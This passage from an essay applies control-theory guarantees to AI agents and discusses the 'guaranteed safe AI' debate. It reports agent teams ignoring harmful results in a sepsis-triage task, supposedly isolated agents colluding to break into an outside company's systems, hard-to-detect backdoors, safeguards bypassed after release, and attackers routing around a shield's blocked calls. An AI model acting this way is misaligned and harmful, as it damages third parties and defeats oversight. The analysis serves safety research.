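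For larger problems, nobody can compute V exactly, so Pandya and colleagues trained a language model with one billion parameters to estimate it and suggest recovery actions. In a simulated driving task described only in text, their model reached the goal in 77.3 percent of runs, compared with 39.5 percent for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 85.2 percent for a controller with access to the true positions. The trained model and GPT-4o each succeeded on seven of eight shopping carts, while the small model had succeeded on five before training.

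The idea of a safe set carries over, but this version comes with no proof. In the driving task, the model overestimated its ability to recover, flagging only 56 percent of the actions from which its own recovery would fail. Training also needs a simulator that reports the real consequences of actions, which many software environments lack.

### Margins that can be measured but not proved

A disk margin guarantees stability for every combination of gain and phase error up to a stated size. The nearest equivalent for an agent is a stress test that degrades one condition at a time and measures how quickly results get worse. Pandya and colleagues made one such comparison with their guardrail, which gave spoken-style advice to a simulated human driver. It raised the driver's success rate from 44.9 to 64.2 percent, and from 26.4 to 41.6 percent when the driver followed only advice that sounded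 urgent. The guardrail therefore still helped after one particular change in the user, but this doesn't establish that it helps users in between, because an agent's behaviour need not change smoothly with its conditions.

Baheri and Wei calculate a traditional margin. Let η be the largest amount by which the earlier history can change the probabilities in any row. Over T steps, this adds at most Tη/2 to the certified risk. On a small grid with 16 steps, the certified risk was 0.072 and the budget was 0.10, so the risk is guaranteed to stay within budget if η is at most 0.0035. The true η on that grid is zero, but the estimate from the logs was 0.14, so sampling noise alone produced an estimate forty times the limit. Engineers can state such a margin, but they may need far more data to check that the environment stays within it.

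In the file system, the certified risk was zero to two decimal places. The shield had apparently blocked every route to harm, in which case the exact probabilities no longer matter. Designers do not need a margin for a dangerous route that they can block completely.

### Building guarantees from parts

Assume-guarantee reasoning proves a property of each component under assumptions about its neighbours, and checks that the neighbours' own guarantees supply those assumptions. Soteria does this for plans. Under its contract, a cancellation procedure either cancels the reservation or leaves it unchanged and denies the request. The proof for a larger plan uses only this contract, not the steps inside the procedure. With ready-made parts like this, the planner produced a fully verified plan in 65 of 68 attempts, compared with 38 of 60 when it had to write everything as a single plan.

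The method fails when the components are agents with duties described in plain language. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. The agents had to choose between these goals, because catching 95 percent meant catching at least 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients, which costs at least $1,445 per patient.

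A team of one manager and eight programmers made worse choices for the patients than a single agent running the same model. The team caught a smaller share of cases, by about 59 percentage points with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five on another task, so the gap does not simply grow with ability. Transcripts suggest that much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams tested the whole program less often, and when they noticed a harmful result, they more often ignored it or treated it as somebody else's job.

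In assume-guarantee terms, the eight modules were each correct, but the program was unsafe because no module's task included the overall requirement. Group chat and mutual review did not reliably fix this. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification from the manager with one programmer who was responsible for the whole system's safety and could edit any file.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) proposes contracts that hold with a stated probability instead of certainty. If each of 50 components breaks its contract with a probability of at most 0.1 percent, the chance that any of them does is at most 5 percent, even if their failures are related. But this requires each component's 0.1 percent limit to hold in the conditions that the other components create, and the sepsis result shows how differently an agent can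 behave alongside other agents.

Redundancy needs an even stronger assumption, which is that the checkers make independent errors. Under that assumption, two checkers that each miss one attack in a thousand will both miss only one in a million. The assumption probably does not hold for two copies of the same language model reading the same poisoned web page.

### Equilibrium and distance do not carry over

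A Lyapunov function measures how far the plant is from a resting point, but an agent's environment usually has neither an agreed measure of distance nor a resting point. Counting changed characters is a poor measure for code, because a one-character edit can break a program while reformatting every line may have no effect on how it runs. In a negotiation, the state includes what the other side wants and believes, and there is no agreed set of variables for describing that. Even a finished task isn't an equilibrium if other people keep editing the same files.

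The same problem affects Du and Chan's suggestion that engineers treat a language model's mistakes as bounded disturbances, because a mistake may have no size to bound. A control law can respond in proportion to an error of 0.1 in a controller gain, but deleting the production folder instead of the test folder has no comparable size. Engineers can still use a few one-sided measures, such as the money left in a budget or the number of attempts left, to show that an agent avoids a particular failure, but not that its behavior will settle.

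### Gain bounds fail for transformers

The sector and slope conditions used for tanh and ReLU do not fit the attention layers in a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. An attention layer computes each token's output as a weighted average over all the tokens, and the weights depend on products of token values.

A miniature version with one number per token shows the effect. Put a token with value x between two others with values a and −a, and weight each token by the exponential of its product with x. The output is then

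(a eᵃˣ − a e⁻ᵃˣ + x eˣ²) / (eᵃˣ + e⁻ᵃˣ + eˣ²), where eˣ² means e to the power x²

The function's slope at x = 0 is (2a² + 1)/3, which is 67 when a = 10 and 6,667 when a = 100. Changing the other tokens can make the slope arbitrarily large, so no fixed pair of lines contains the graph for every choice of those tokens.

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, changed the transformer architecture so that it has a Lipschitz bound. They rescaled attention, removed the usual normalisation layers and, after every training step, limited how strongly each weight matrix can amplify a signal. The table shows results for a model with 145 million parameters trained on internet text.

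| Limit on each weight matrix | Proven Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |
| Standard transformer | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |

A small-gain test requires the rest of the loop to have a gain below one divided by the bound. With a bound of 10, the gain must be below 0.1. Some systems could meet that limit, but a model with this bound has lost almost half its accuracy. With a bound of 10²⁶⁴, the limit is so small that the test is useless.

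The model's true sensitivity is probably far smaller than the bound of 10²⁶⁴. On one batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest internal value was 160, compared with 148,480 in the standard transformer. The bound is so large because it combines the worst case of every layer. Better estimation methods such as LipSDP might reduce it greatly.

Even a tight bound on changes in the model's scores would not guarantee that an agent's action stays the same, because the agent has to choose one action based on those scores. If "read" and "delete" have nearly equal scores, a tiny change can switch the agent from one to the other. The bound also measures distance between the vectors that represent tokens, and a small distance does not guarantee a small difference in meaning.

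### The uncertainty set does not stay fixed

Robust control can handle an opponent whose options are known, such as one that picks the worst permitted actuator error at every step. In software, however, people can invent options that the certificate doesn't cover. An attacker who knows which calls a shield blocks can look for a permitted sequence of calls with the same effect. Ordinary users also adapt. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) mentions that human drivers might drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they get used to them, which would undermine a safety estimate based on earlier driving.

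*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) analyses agents that rearrange their own control systems, but it assumes that the designer fixes the library of tools before deployment. An agent that can write programs and reach the internet can add to that library and make new connections. In August 2026 METR, an independent evaluator, reported that supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI evaluation had communicated with one another and joined in breaking into an outside company's systems. A proof that assumed the agents were isolated would not have applied to them.

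The containment layer therefore matters more than the model of the agent's behaviour. If firewalls, permissions and separate machines prevent new connections, the uncertainty set stays fixed and a certificate such as Baheri and Wei's can hold. The proof then assumes that these barriers work, so engineers have to test them as carefully as they would test a motor.

### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

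Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this kind of assurance to AI in general. What they call a "guaranteed safe" system has three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The verifier may produce a proof, an upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate that approaches such a bound as computation increases. A control certificate has the same structure, with the plant model and its uncertainty set as the world model.

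Their main argument is that tests alone are not enough. Despite months of evaluation, users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, and a developer could hide a backdoor that is practically impossible to detect without knowing the trigger. They compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory brought the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade.

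The strongest objection is that the world model may be wrong, in which case the proof can be correct and still irrelevant, as with the certificate for a growth factor of 1.2 on a plant whose factor was 1.3. An engineer can measure a growth factor, but a model that predicts whether an agent's emails will harm someone has to cover people, companies and laws, and the definition requires it to include every future effect that matters for safety. The bridge comparison is also weaker here, because steel does not change its behaviour in response to the engineer's calculations.

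One reply is that the model need not be accurate as long as it errs on the side of caution. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for this where feasible, and suggest using several models or a probability distribution over models. But a model can be too cautious to be useful. In the one-neuron loop, no certificate can cover any region if the uncertainty set includes growth factors of 1.8 or more. Baheri and Wei's most cautious shield permits only HALT, which is perfectly safe but gets no work done. A distribution over models avoids this extreme, but it protects only against possibilities that somebody has given enough weight.

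Defenders can also point to checks during operation. Soteria stops if a tool returns a result that contradicts the tool's contract, since its proofs are then no longer reliable. This can reveal a wrong model early, but only after the first surprising result, so it works best when the agent's actions are reversible. Defenders can add that testing also relies on assumptions, mainly that the future will resemble the test, and that writing down a world model at least lets critics examine its assumptions.

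I find the objection convincing for an agent with open access to the internet and to people, because nobody has a world model that would support the guarantee. The objection is much weaker for an agent limited to a few tools whose effects engineers can list and test. The proposal and its critics may differ more in their examples than in their reasoning.

AI systems now write machine-checked proofs that run to millions of lines, so the verifier's part of the job is quickly getting easier. A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from a world model, however long the proof, but not that the model correctly describes how a company's payment service or the next user will behave.
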